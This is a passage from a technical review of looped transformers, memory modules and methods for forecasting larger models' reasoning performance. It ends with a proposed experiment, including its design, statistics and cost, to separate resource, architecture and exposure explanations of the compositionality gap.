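If loops add computation but no storage, a model might do best with both loops and extra memory. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (Frey, Shomali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of about 200 million parameters, trained on 14 billion tokens. Each of the 12 layers learned how often to repeat itself, up to a maximum. Some models also had 1,024 memory slots per layer and 512 shared ones, which they filled during training. The slots added about 10 million parameters.

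The table shows accuracy on commonsense questions and the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of maths text. Fewer bits mean better prediction.

| Model | Commonsense accuracy | Bits per byte, maths |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 47.7% | 2.163 |
| 12 layers, up to three runs | 50.1% | 1.687 |
| 12 layers, up to three runs, with memory | 51.1% | 1.616 |
| 36 layers | 52.3% | 1.801 |
| 36 wider layers | 53.5% | 1.761 |

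Frey and colleagues conclude that loops mainly help maths and that memory helps the model recover commonsense performance. However, the memory row shows the best of three versions, which differed only in how readily the model used its memory at the start of training. All three predicted maths text better than the looped model without memory, but the two versions not shown scored 47.2% and 48.1% on commonsense questions, below the 50.1% of the model without memory. Memory therefore improved the prediction of maths text more reliably than commonsense accuracy, contrary to what their conclusion would suggest. Frey and colleagues also didn't measure whether the models got maths answers right, and a model can predict maths text better without solving more problems.

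### What happens inside the loop

A looped model might carry out a few steps of a method on each pass, or it might only imitate a deeper network. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a task with known intermediate results. The prompt listed the links of a ring of 16 points in shuffled order, and the model had to output the point reached after a given number of steps around the ring.

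A block of four layers applied eight times learned the task in all five training runs, while a network with 32 separate layers failed in all five. With a lower learning rate, the 32-layer network succeeded in four runs out of five, so it could solve the task but was harder to train. Because both networks did the same amount of computation, this difference makes it hard to treat looping as only a way to add computation.

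The two networks also solved the task differently. Probes of the looped model's internal numbers showed the intermediate points appearing gradually and in order over its passes. In the 32-layer network, they all appeared between layers 26 and 30 on a four-step problem. When Sesodia and colleagues copied internal numbers into the looped model from a prompt with a different starting point, its answer changed accordingly, so it was using these intermediate results.

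Recalling a stored fact can also take several passes, but it doesn't have to. In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented biographies and measured how much of a fact they could decode after each pass. In models with eight passes, 95% of the final information was available after about four passes if the model had memorised 20,000 people, and after almost seven if it had memorised 100,000. When the researchers trained the models to give the right answer after every pass, nearly all the information was available after the first one.

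Ordinary networks of the same depth retrieved most facts near their last layers, which is probably too late to answer questions like "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?"

Massoli and colleagues also showed that an existing looped model answers such questions by building on what it retrieved in earlier passes. When they replaced the model's representation of an intermediate answer with the representation of a different answer, the later steps and the final answer changed to match. When the replacement represented the same intermediate answer but reached by another route, the final answer stayed the same in over 99.5% of cases.

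### Do more loops solve longer problems?

Running a loop for longer often doesn't solve longer problems, though it should if the loop has learned a general method. The reasoning version of the larger Ouro model, which was trained with four passes, scored 50.3% on the 2025 AIME contest with four passes and 24.3% with eight. Sesodia's looped model mostly failed on a ring of 32 points, even after training on that size. Across three training runs, it learned to follow six steps in one run, one step in another and none in the third.

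*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) looked for designs that keep working when run for more passes. Small models were trained on chess puzzles, sudokus and running sums over 32-bit strings, then tested on harder puzzles and 512-bit strings. The reliable designs fed the original problem back in on every pass and normalised the result of each pass to keep its values in a stable range. Models that weren't given the problem again got none of the 512-bit sums right.

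A likely mathematical explanation is that if each pass depends only on the result of the last one, a stable model almost always settles into one of a set of states that is the same for every problem. The problem can still affect which state the model reaches, but the model gradually loses the problem's details. Extra passes therefore help only if the design lets the model use them, and a model that fails with more loops may have the wrong kind of loop rather than too little computation.

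### Does storage serve recall and computation serve reasoning?

The claim would be wrong about storage if adding more of it kept improving reasoning while computation stayed fixed and fresh training text was plentiful. DeepSeek's Engram, a memory module described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), provides some evidence of this. It lets a model look up short, familiar sequences of tokens instead of working them out in its layers. Engram raised scores by 3.4 points on MMLU (a test of knowledge), 5.0 on BBH (a set of general reasoning tasks) and 2.4 on MATH. The paper's explanation is that lookup frees the early layers from reconstructing fixed patterns, which leaves more layers for reasoning. If so, storage can substitute for computation, and the two don't have separate roles.

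The claim about computation would fail if loops increased the number of facts a model can store. Zhu and colleagues' measurement of two bits per parameter is good evidence that they don't, at least in models with up to 40 million parameters. The claim would also be in doubt if models without loops could match the reasoning gains of loops without extra computation, and one result suggests they can. Saunshi and colleagues trained a 24-layer model without loops, using a penalty that made successive blocks of layers resemble one another. It did no more computation per token than the plain 24-layer model, but scored 36.4% on maths problems, compared with the plain model's 29.3%, and 57.2% on simple reasoning, compared with 47.5%.

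Those scores are slightly higher than those of any of their looped models. They came from the best of five versions, and a weaker penalty lowered the simple reasoning score to 42.5%, so the result needs repeating. If it holds up, much of the benefit of loops comes from the effect that similar layers have on learning, which would support changing the design more than simply adding computation.

The tests don't cleanly separate recall from reasoning. Nakamura and colleagues count HellaSwag as a test of memory, whereas Jelassi and colleagues include it among the commonsense tests they use to measure reasoning. Even a school maths problem requires a model to know what words mean and how many days are in a week. Shortest-path and shuffled-ring tasks avoid this problem, but they are very different from the questions people ask chatbots.

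These experiments also don't measure the reasoning gap directly, because they compare different kinds of task rather than familiar and altered versions of the same one. Nakamura and colleagues came closest by testing their models on both GSM8K and GSM-Plus, but they used different numbers of worked examples in the prompts. Retesting the same models with matching prompts could show whether extra experts lower the retained share or just worsen maths performance in general.

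## How far can experiments on today's models predict larger ones?

Most of the experiments with loops and extra experts used models that a university laboratory could afford to train. By the 6ND formula, training an ordinary model with a billion parameters on 250 billion tokens takes 1.5 × 10²¹ operations. That is about the largest size that Saunshi and colleagues used. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 330,000 times as many.

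### How far a forecast must reach

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year.

Two things could pull the higher rate down towards the lower one. First, as Epoch AI points out, Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded faster than the world's chip supply, but once they use much of that supply, their growth will depend on how fast it grows. Second, training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, but runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Epoch AI expects the leading models to reach that limit around 2027, though companies could respond by using more chips.

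The table shows how far compute would grow from the end of 2026 at each rate, with the factors of ten in brackets:

| Growth per year | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 6 times (0.8) | 39 times (1.6) |
| 5 times | 25 times (1.4) | 625 times (2.8) |

A company that experiments on its best current model therefore has to extrapolate over roughly two or three factors of ten to reach the scale of models in 2030. Researchers with a billion-parameter model have to extrapolate over eight or nine.

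Better algorithms extend the distance further. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates, which all imply that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every six to eight months. This is equivalent to about a threefold increase in compute each year, so compute totals alone are a poor guide to when an ability will arrive. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, under a fifth of Grok 4's total, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on figures newly disclosed by Anthropic.

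### From loss to correct answers

The standard way to forecast a larger model's score on a task has two steps. Researchers first train several small models, fit the scaling law to their losses and use it to predict the larger model's loss. They then plot the small models' accuracy on the task against their loss, fit a second curve and read off the accuracy at the predicted loss.

The first step, predicting loss, usually works well. The second, predicting accuracy from loss, is fragile because accuracy can change steeply with loss. If accuracy rises from 20% to 80% while loss falls from 0.9 to 0.8, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss shifts the predicted accuracy by 12 points. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lourie and colleagues in which only a minority of scaling laws for tasks extrapolated reliably. It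 also cites Liu and colleagues, who found that models with nearly identical loss could differ substantially in what they could do.

Another method takes less compute because it requires no training. Researchers collect the scores of many public models on many tests, reduce them to a few underlying abilities, and estimate how scores on a new test depend on those abilities. This gives plenty of data points, but it doesn't separate the effect of model size from the effects of training text and post-training.

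Both methods need models that score above chance, and small models often don't. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which models with 300 million to 3 billion parameters did no better than guessing on GSM8K and MMLU. To get around this, Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on examples of the task, which can raise a weak model's score above chance, so that the trend starts at a smaller model size that researchers can afford. This method was among the least accurate of those that Koh and colleagues compared.

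Fine-tuning is also a poor way to study the reasoning gap. The examples expose the model to the kind of problem missing from its earlier training, so the fine-tuned model no longer shows how a model without that exposure would behave.

### Measuring progress before the first correct answer

A model that never solves a problem may still be getting closer. Suppose a solution contains 50 tokens that the model must get right. If it gives each one a probability of 80%, it will produce the solution about once in 70,000 attempts. At 90% per token it succeeds in 0.5% of attempts, at 95% in 8%, and at 99% in 61%. Anyone who measured only accuracy would see no progress for a long time and then a sudden new ability.

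Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that abilities appear suddenly because of all-or-nothing scores like this one, and that a gradual score would show steady improvement. Koh and colleagues found some support for this. Their billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 was so noisy that it seemed to fall during training, while the probability the model gave to correct answers rose smoothly. But on benchmarks whose reference answers looked unlike ordinary training text, the probabilities were at least as noisy as the accuracy, so a gradual score is not enough to make an ability predictable.

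The argument also doesn't solve the practical problem, because users need whole solutions and somebody still has to convert the smooth score back into accuracy. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

Koh and colleagues' method, rBridge, has a much stronger model write a solution and measures the probability the small model assigns to each token. Tokens to which the stronger model gave higher probability count for more, so the essential steps outweigh the formatting. The researchers compared a billion-parameter model with models of 13 and 32 billion parameters at 15 stages of training, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens. Using four fifths of the stages, they fitted curves relating the small model's rBridge score to the large model's accuracy. The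 curves predicted accuracy at the remaining stages with an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 points, and explained 83% to 87% of the variation in accuracy across the stages used to fit them.

That is impressive, but fitting the curve requires results from the large model itself, so the method can't forecast a model that nobody has trained. Most of the predicted stages also fell between stages the researchers had used to fit the curve. The method is more obviously useful for choosing training data. Using proxies with under 100 million parameters, it ranked 80.8% of dataset pairs correctly for a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

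Patel and colleagues did without the strong model's confidence. They ran each candidate model once over solutions from three strong open models and computed 80 statistics, such as how often the solution's next token was among the candidate's top five guesses. They used a learned combination of these statistics to rank 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on tests that were not used to fit it. Its average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text and 0.33 for rBridge. The comparison slightly favors the learned combination, because 60% of the ranked models were also used to choose it.

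The researchers also used earlier stages of training to predict accuracy later on. Over an 18-fold increase in compute, their predictions had about half the error of existing methods.

An 18-fold increase is 1.3 factors of ten, and going from 1 to 32 billion parameters on the same text is 1.5. These methods may soon be good enough to forecast the next model in a series, but nobody has shown that they work over eight or nine factors of ten. They also forecast accuracy, not the reasoning gap. If the forecasts for the familiar and the matched test each have an independent error of about 1.5 points, the forecast of the gap is off by about two points. A model may also assign a high probability to a reference solution because it has seen it before, so researchers would need solutions to the altered problems as well. Otherwise they would only be predicting success on the familiar ones.

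### Longer answers as a stand-in for larger models

Until the models of 2030 are available, researchers can let a current model compute for longer on each problem. If the longer answers close the gap between apparent and genuine reasoning, perhaps a larger model would close it too.

By one rough estimate, a model needs 1,000 times as much computation per answer to match 100 times as much training compute. At that rate, matching a 625-fold larger training run would take about 16,000 times as much computation per answer, so a 2,000-token answer would grow to more than 30 million tokens. In practice, most of those tokens would have to go into separate attempts, which help only if there is a way to identify the correct one.

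The benefit of extra computation per answer also varies between models and tests. OpenAI's chart for o1 shows its score on the AIME contest rising from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much computation per answer, but on some other tests the gains stop earlier. Reinforcement learning changes the benefit too, because it teaches models to use longer chains of thought. Epoch AI discusses an estimate that a developer needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much computation per answer. It thinks this may be too pessimistic, because there is little data and the training has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3.

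More computation also helps with some parts of a problem much more than with others. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had people and models play a game with four buttons. One button shows red nine times in ten, and the others show red half the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the biased button. A player can lose by choosing uninformative presses or by drawing the wrong conclusion from the results, and the researchers measured the loss from each separately.

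Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by an average of 10.9 points, but the loss from badly chosen button presses by only 3.0. GPT-OSS-20B wrote more when choosing a button than when drawing its conclusion, so a shortage of tokens doesn't explain the difference. People chose presses better than every model, though they drew worse conclusions than several models that reasoned at length. A researcher who used longer answers as a stand-in for scale would conclude that larger models will still choose presses badly, but the experiment doesn't show whether they will.

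Increasing a model's size and having it write out its reasoning can fix different faults. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, size helped with long histories, while written reasoning helped with self-conditioning on earlier mistakes. So if a gap disappears when a model writes more, the model already had the knowledge and needed more steps or more working memory. If the gap remains, a larger model might still close it.

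### How many models, and how many questions?

Suppose researchers train one model design with successive tenfold increases in compute and measure the reasoning gap each time. These are two patterns they might find, in percentage points:

| Tenfold increases | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap levels off at 14 | 30 | 22 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 14.5 |
| Gap tends to zero | 30 | 21 | 14.7 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
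| Difference | 0 | 1 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 7.8 | 9.5 |

After k increases, the first gap is 14 + 16 × 0.5ᵏ points, which levels off at 14, and the second is 30 × 0.7ᵏ points, which tends to zero. The first pattern would count against the resource explanation, and the second would support it. But with only two models (k = 0 and k = 1), the patterns differ by just one point, since both gaps start at 30 and fall to 22 and 21.

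Chance alone can easily produce a difference of one point. If a model has accuracy p₁ on the familiar test and p₂ on the matched one, with n questions in each, the standard error of the gap in points is

100 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

With accuracies of 80% and 58% and 1,000 questions in each test, the standard error of the gap between the accuracies is 2.0 points. Researchers would need more than 31,000 questions per test to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in the gap at the usual 5% significance level. By the fourth model the patterns are 5.7 points apart, so about 1,000 questions per test would be enough.

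That assumes the researchers know both curves in advance, but they have to fit them to their data, and a slower decline towards zero can look a lot like levelling off. The curve 29.2 × 0.798ᵏ gives gaps of 29.2, 23.3, 18.6 and 14.8, all within 1.3 points of 30, 22, 18 and 16. Yet after seven increases it predicts a gap of 6 points, while the curve that levels off predicts 14.

The table shows roughly how many questions researchers would need for an 80% chance of showing that the gap has a floor, if the gap follows the first pattern. The estimates are for models that all score about 80% on the familiar test.

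| Models | Range of compute | Questions in each test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100-fold | 32,000 |
| 4 | 1,000-fold | 8,000 |
| 5 | 10,000-fold | 3,200 |
| 6 | 100,000-fold | 1,800 |

Testing another model improves predictions about larger ones more than adding questions does, at least up to about five models. GSM8K's test set has only about 1,300 problems, and many studies of altered problems used a few hundred or fewer.

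Adding more questions also can't remove the random differences between training runs. Suppose retraining a model from a different random start typically changes its gap by one point. An experiment with four models, each trained once, would then detect the floor only about half the time, even with unlimited questions. Six models would still be enough with about 3,100 questions per test.

A very small model that solves only 20% of the familiar test can't have a gap of 30 points, so the gap may grow with model size before it shrinks. The retained share avoids this problem but is imprecise when a model gets few familiar problems right. No calculation of this kind can rule out a change beyond the range that researchers tested, so a gap that levels off over five factors of ten could still start to close again at the seventh.

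### When the methods change too

These calculations assume that only compute changes. Comparisons of commercial models rarely meet that condition, as figures from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, show. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the loss isn't affected by the reinforcement learning that follows. The table gives the figures that IT之家 reports for four OpenAI models. The last column is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks.

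| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored 12 points below o3 on the index, so a forecast from loss alone would have wrongly ranked it above o3.

Combining companies in one graph makes trends even harder to extrapolate. Progress on such indices sped up around 2024, but Epoch AI notes that reasoning tokens, heavier reinforcement learning and longer computation per answer all arrived within a few months of one another. Progress on a measure based on WeirdML, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, didn't speed up. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's pace of progress doubled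 once, in 2024, and Anthropic's doubled once, in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have adopted the same kind of training later. If so, treating its speed-up as the start of a new trend would mean extrapolating from a one-off change.

Pretraining loss is supposed to be predictable, but its trend has broken too. In November 2026, OpenAI published its base models' loss on a held-out sample of its own code, reported as log-perplexity, which is another name for this loss. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI says a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76.

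Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, which evaluates AI models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Anyone extending the earlier trend from o3's loss of 0.90 would have expected OpenAI to need more than six years to reach 0.76, an improvement that takes less than 11 months at the new rate.

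OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work. On the forum LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a more specific, compatible explanation. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, it applied two years of research at once and increased compute in several quick steps. If so, the slow years were the anomaly, and neither the slow trend nor the faster one that followed is a good guide to the future.

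Part of the bend may also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and loss per token depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. The sample of code is also small. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but doubts it himself. Comparing models from different companies is harder still. Microsoft could report that its MAI-2 base model, with a loss of 0.819, was close to GPT-5.6 Sol only because it used OpenAI's tokenizer and test text.

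Loss also has a floor (the E in the scaling law), and nobody knows how high it is. Pachocki expects that as models approach this floor, progress in loss will seem to slow, while ever smaller reductions in loss bring larger gains in ability. If so, a flattening loss curve would not mean that reasoning had stopped improving.

Small experiments can also fail to show the benefit of a new method. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes innovations that help little or even do harm in small training runs but help substantially in large ones. As an invented example, a mixture-of-experts design might be 1.1 times as efficient as a dense one at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A laboratory that tested both designs only at the smaller size would have little reason to switch. The same could be true of looped transformers,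 which Schwethelm and colleagues found no better at reasoning than ordinary models of modest size. Comparing two designs at a single size is therefore weak evidence for or against the architecture explanation. Researchers need to measure the advantage at several sizes and see whether it grows.

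## Which experiment would separate a shortage of resources from a flaw of architecture?

Two experiments from 2026 come close to answering this question, but their results seem to contradict each other. Karmim and colleagues found that ordinary transformers could not combine facts about people who had never appeared in a combined statement during training. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues got looped transformers to combine facts that had never appeared in such a statement.

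Kohli and colleagues invented 2,000 entities linked by 40,000 facts, and kept 5% of the facts out of every training example that combined facts. A model that ran its four layers twice learned to chain these facts. An ordinary model with eight layers does the same amount of computation, but it never correctly answered a question that required chaining them, however long it trained. It could work out the intermediate entity, but it had apparently stored the next fact only in its early layers, which had already run.

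Kohli and colleagues held out facts, but each entity had about 20, so practically all entities still appeared in combined statements through their other facts. They didn't test entities that never appeared in such statements. Karmim and colleagues did, but they didn't try a looped model. An experiment that varies both whether the model is looped and whether the held-out entities appear in combined statements could show which of them matters.

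### The design

The following design is this reference's own proposal. Nobody has run it, but most of its parts come from published experiments.

Researchers would train ordinary transformers with 100 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch, each on 20 tokens per parameter. At every size, they would also train four variants. The numbers are multiples of the basic model's:

| Model | Stored parameters | Layers run per token | Computation per token | Text |
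|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| More experts | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Looped | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Deeper | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| More text | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The looped model and the deeper model run the same number of layers, so if the looped model does better, the reason can't be depth and is probably repetition. The deeper model and the model with more experts store the same number of parameters, so a difference between them suggests that computation is the cause.

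Looped models often include a step between passes that normalises the intermediate result and adds back the output of the first layers. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, added this step to a transformer without loops. At 10²⁰ operations, a standard transformer without the step needed 1.25 times as much compute to reach the same loss. All five models should therefore include the step, or the looped model could perform better because of the step rather than the loops.

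Each model would train on two versions of the text, which makes ten arms. In both versions, 90% comes from a public collection of web pages, code and mathematics, and 5% consists of short biographies of invented people. The last 5% contains combined statements in the exposed version, such as the birthplace of somebody's friend without the friend's name, and neutral text of the same length in the unexposed version. The number of biographies stays the same because in some of Karmim's mixtures, which had less room for biographies, accuracy on single facts about held-out people fell to about 40%.

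The experiment would use 10,500 invented people. The combined statements cover 5,000 of them, another 5,000 never appear in one, and the remaining 500 serve only to teach the models the question format. Friends always belong to the same group. If a biography takes 100 tokens, each person's biography appears about 100 times in the smallest basic run and 1,000 times in the largest. The facts take up fewer than 100 bits per person. At the two bits per parameter that Zhu and colleagues measured, all of them would fill about half a percent of the smallest model's capacity, so a model that fails to combine them will not have run out of storage.

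A second task would show whether the results hold beyond biographies. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) used shuffled-ring puzzles like the one Sesodia and colleagues gave their looped model. The prompt contains everything the model needs, so the model doesn't have to recall anything. These puzzles would make up some of the last 5% of the text, with one step each in the unexposed version and up to four in the exposed one.

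### The tests

All the questions about people would have two steps, except in the last test:

| Test | What the model has seen |
|---|---|
| Familiar | The combined statement itself |
| Altered | Other combined statements about the same person |
| Held-out facts | Combined statements about the person, but never with this fact |
| Held-out people | Only single facts about the person and the friend |
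| Longer | Two-step statements, while the question has three or four steps |

The main measure would be the compositionality gap for held-out people, which is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those for which it can recall both facts. This measure works even for models whose training text contained no combined statements. Those models have no familiar test, so the reasoning gap between the familiar and held-out tests would be a second measure only for the exposed version.

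The longer questions should not decide the result. Allen-Zhu avoids emphasising problems longer than those in training, because scores on them depend heavily on random seeds and the order of the training data.

Each model would answer every question directly, after writing out the steps, and after meaningless filler of the same length.

One question for each held-out person gives 5,000 questions. If a model knows both facts for 4,500 of them, the standard error of the gap is at most 0.75 points. More questions would add little precision, because accuracy varies by more than this between training runs. Allen-Zhu reports that random starting values and data order can change accuracy by 2 to 4 points in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

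Repeated runs are therefore more useful than extra questions. If the gap has a standard deviation of three points across runs, the difference between two arms has a standard error of 1.9 points with five runs each and 2.4 points with three. Models learn some tasks either completely or not at all. If the looped model succeeded in all five runs on such a task and the deeper one failed in all five, the probability of that split arising by chance would be 1 in 252. With three runs each, it would be 1 in 20.

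### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how each change should affect the compositionality gap for held-out people if only one explanation is right. The first five changes apply to models whose training text has no combined statements. The models answer directly in every row except the last.

| Change | Resource explanation | Architecture explanation | Exposure explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
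| Ten times the parameters and text | Falls | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| Four times the stored parameters | Falls if storage is short | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| Same layers run four times | Falls, but no more than with separate layers | Falls most | Hardly changes |
| Four times as many separate layers | Falls | Falls less than with loops | Hardly changes |
| Four times the text | Falls | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
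| Combined statements about other people | Hardly changes | Hardly changes without loops | Falls in every design |
| Written steps | Falls, and further in larger models | Nearly disappears | Falls only if training showed such steps |

Models may well close the gap when they write out their steps, yet still do poorly when they answer directly. This result would fit both the architecture and the resource explanation, because writing out steps lets a model use more tokens to do computation that its limited number of layers can't do in one pass.

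The other arms help interpret this result. If filler works as well as written steps, the model lacked computation, but not necessarily sequential steps. If only written steps help and the deeper model also closes the gap when it answers directly, ordinary scaling can supply the missing steps. If the looped model closes the gap and the deeper one doesn't, the model needs a different architecture to close it in a single pass, although written steps can compensate.

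Combined statements might also help only the looped models. In that case, neither exposure to such statements nor the looped design would be enough alone, and a study that varied one at a time would miss their combined effect.

### A decision rule

The researchers should publish their rule before they start the billion-parameter runs. They should also choose one version of each design in advance, since Frey and colleagues based their conclusion about memory on the best of three versions. A reasonable threshold is 10 points, about four standard errors with three runs per arm:

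- The resource explanation gains support if the basic model's gap falls by at least 10 points from 100 million to 1 billion parameters without combined statements, and the looped model does no more than 10 points better than the deeper one.
- The architecture explanation gains support if the looped model's gap is at least 10 points smaller than the deeper model's at both 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and this advantage doesn't shrink with size.
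- The exposure explanation gains support if combined statements about other people reduce the basic model's gap by at least 10 points at both of those sizes.

The results can support more than one explanation. If the gap is above 95% or below 5% in every arm, the test was too hard or too easy to reveal the cause.

The test could easily be too hard, as it was for Karmim's models. The rule should therefore include the test on held-out facts as a fallback. Kohli's looped models passed a similar test, so at least one design can succeed at it.

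### What it would cost

By the 6ND formula, a basic run with 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁸ × (2 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. The looped, deeper and more-text models each take four times as much compute, so training all five models takes as much as 14 basic runs, and training them on both versions of the text takes as much as 28.

| Parameters | One basic run | Ten arms, once each | Runs per arm | All runs | H200 hours |
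|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 5 | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 160 |
| 300 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 5 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1,400 |
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 3 | 1.0 × 10²² | 9,300 |

That makes 130 runs and about 10,900 hours on Nvidia's H200 chip. The estimate assumes 30% utilisation, or 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second out of a peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴.

Published runs suggest that this is realistic. In a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu (2026) used about 40,000 H200 hours to train a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which works out at 34% utilisation. Karmim and colleagues trained their smallest model for about eight hours on four H100s, which have the same peak speed as H200s, at roughly 26% utilisation.

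Tuning, failed runs and the additional checks described below might bring the total to 15,000 chip-hours. Allen-Zhu's run cost roughly $100,000, or $2.50 per chip-hour. At that rate, the experiment would cost about $37,500. A server with eight chips would finish it in about 11 weeks. Mixture-of-experts models often run less efficiently, but even at half the assumed speed, the experiment would cost less than one of Allen-Zhu's largest runs.

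Other groups have run projects of this size. Schwethelm and colleagues trained 116 models to measure the value of a loop, though they used at most 2.15 × 10¹⁹ operations to train each one.

### Predicting larger models before testing them

Results from three model sizes can't show where a trend ends, so the researchers should use them to predict the gap in larger existing models and publish the predictions before testing those models.

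This requires larger models with known training text. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) selects several such model families with checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes the oldest of these families, Pythia, and repeated runs of its smaller models. Newer releases include *Olmo 3* (2025) and *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss model with open training data.

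| Models | Parameters | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion | Compare sizes trained on the same 300 billion tokens |
| Repeated Pythia runs | 14 to 410 million | Measure random variation across ten runs per size |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7 and 13 billion | Compare newer models across sizes |
| Amber and Crystal | 7 billion each | Compare different training texts at one size |
| Olmo 3 | Up to 32 billion | Trace written reasoning back to the training data |
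| Apertus 1.5 | 8 billion | Follow the gap through each stage of post-training |

The best targets for prediction may be the Delphi models from Marin, an open AI project. Marin trained models of many sizes with one recipe, and according to its *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, anyone can recreate the training mixture from public collections of web text, code and mathematics. If the proposed experiment used the same mixture for its ordinary text, its small models would closely resemble the Delphi models. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* describes a version with 25 billion parameters trained on 628 billion tokens. Training it took about 9.4 × 10²² operations, nearly 800 times as many as a billion-parameter basic run.

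Delphi has no information about the invented people, so testing the predictions requires other questions. One option is a test from Allen-Zhu's 2026 paper that supplies all the facts in the prompt. The prompt first lists three people with their birth years. It then introduces three more people and states whose birth year each of them shares. The model has to give the birth year of someone in this second group. Random guessing scores 33.3%. Ordinary transformers with 8 billion parameters scored about 50% after training on a trillion tokens, and every other model was within five points of chance. In a version with five birth years and no matching step, all the models scored at least 99.1%.

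The researchers could also ask two-step questions about real people and places. Because the training text is public, they can count how often each subject appears in the same document as its answer, and how often the subject appears in other combined statements.

Suppose the small models' compositionality gap on rarely combined subjects is 90%, 84% and 78% at the three sizes. If this trend continues, the gap will be about 61% at 25 billion parameters. If the gap has levelled off, it will stay near 78%. The exposure explanation predicts a gap of about 78% for rarely combined subjects and a much lower one for frequently combined subjects, whatever the model's size. About 1,000 questions of each kind would be enough to distinguish 61% from 78%.

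Researchers have made similar predictions about loss. Schwethelm and colleagues trained two more models with about 20 times the largest budget in their main experiment. The looped model's loss was 0.061 higher than the other's, within the range of 0.05 to 0.08 they had measured on smaller models. Chen and colleagues correctly predicted a model's loss at eight times the largest budget used in their fit. Predicting the reasoning gap over an 800-fold increase is much more ambitious, so testing should start with OLMo 2 and the smaller Delphi models.

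### How the experiment could mislead

Using invented people mostly prevents leaked answers, since their friends and birthplaces are random. The researchers still need to search the public text for the invented names. They should also stop the model from reading across documents during training, because training programs often pack several short texts into one window. This could put a held-out person's biography next to the friend's and accidentally give the model the combination. For tests of larger open models, the researchers should search the published training data for the test questions.

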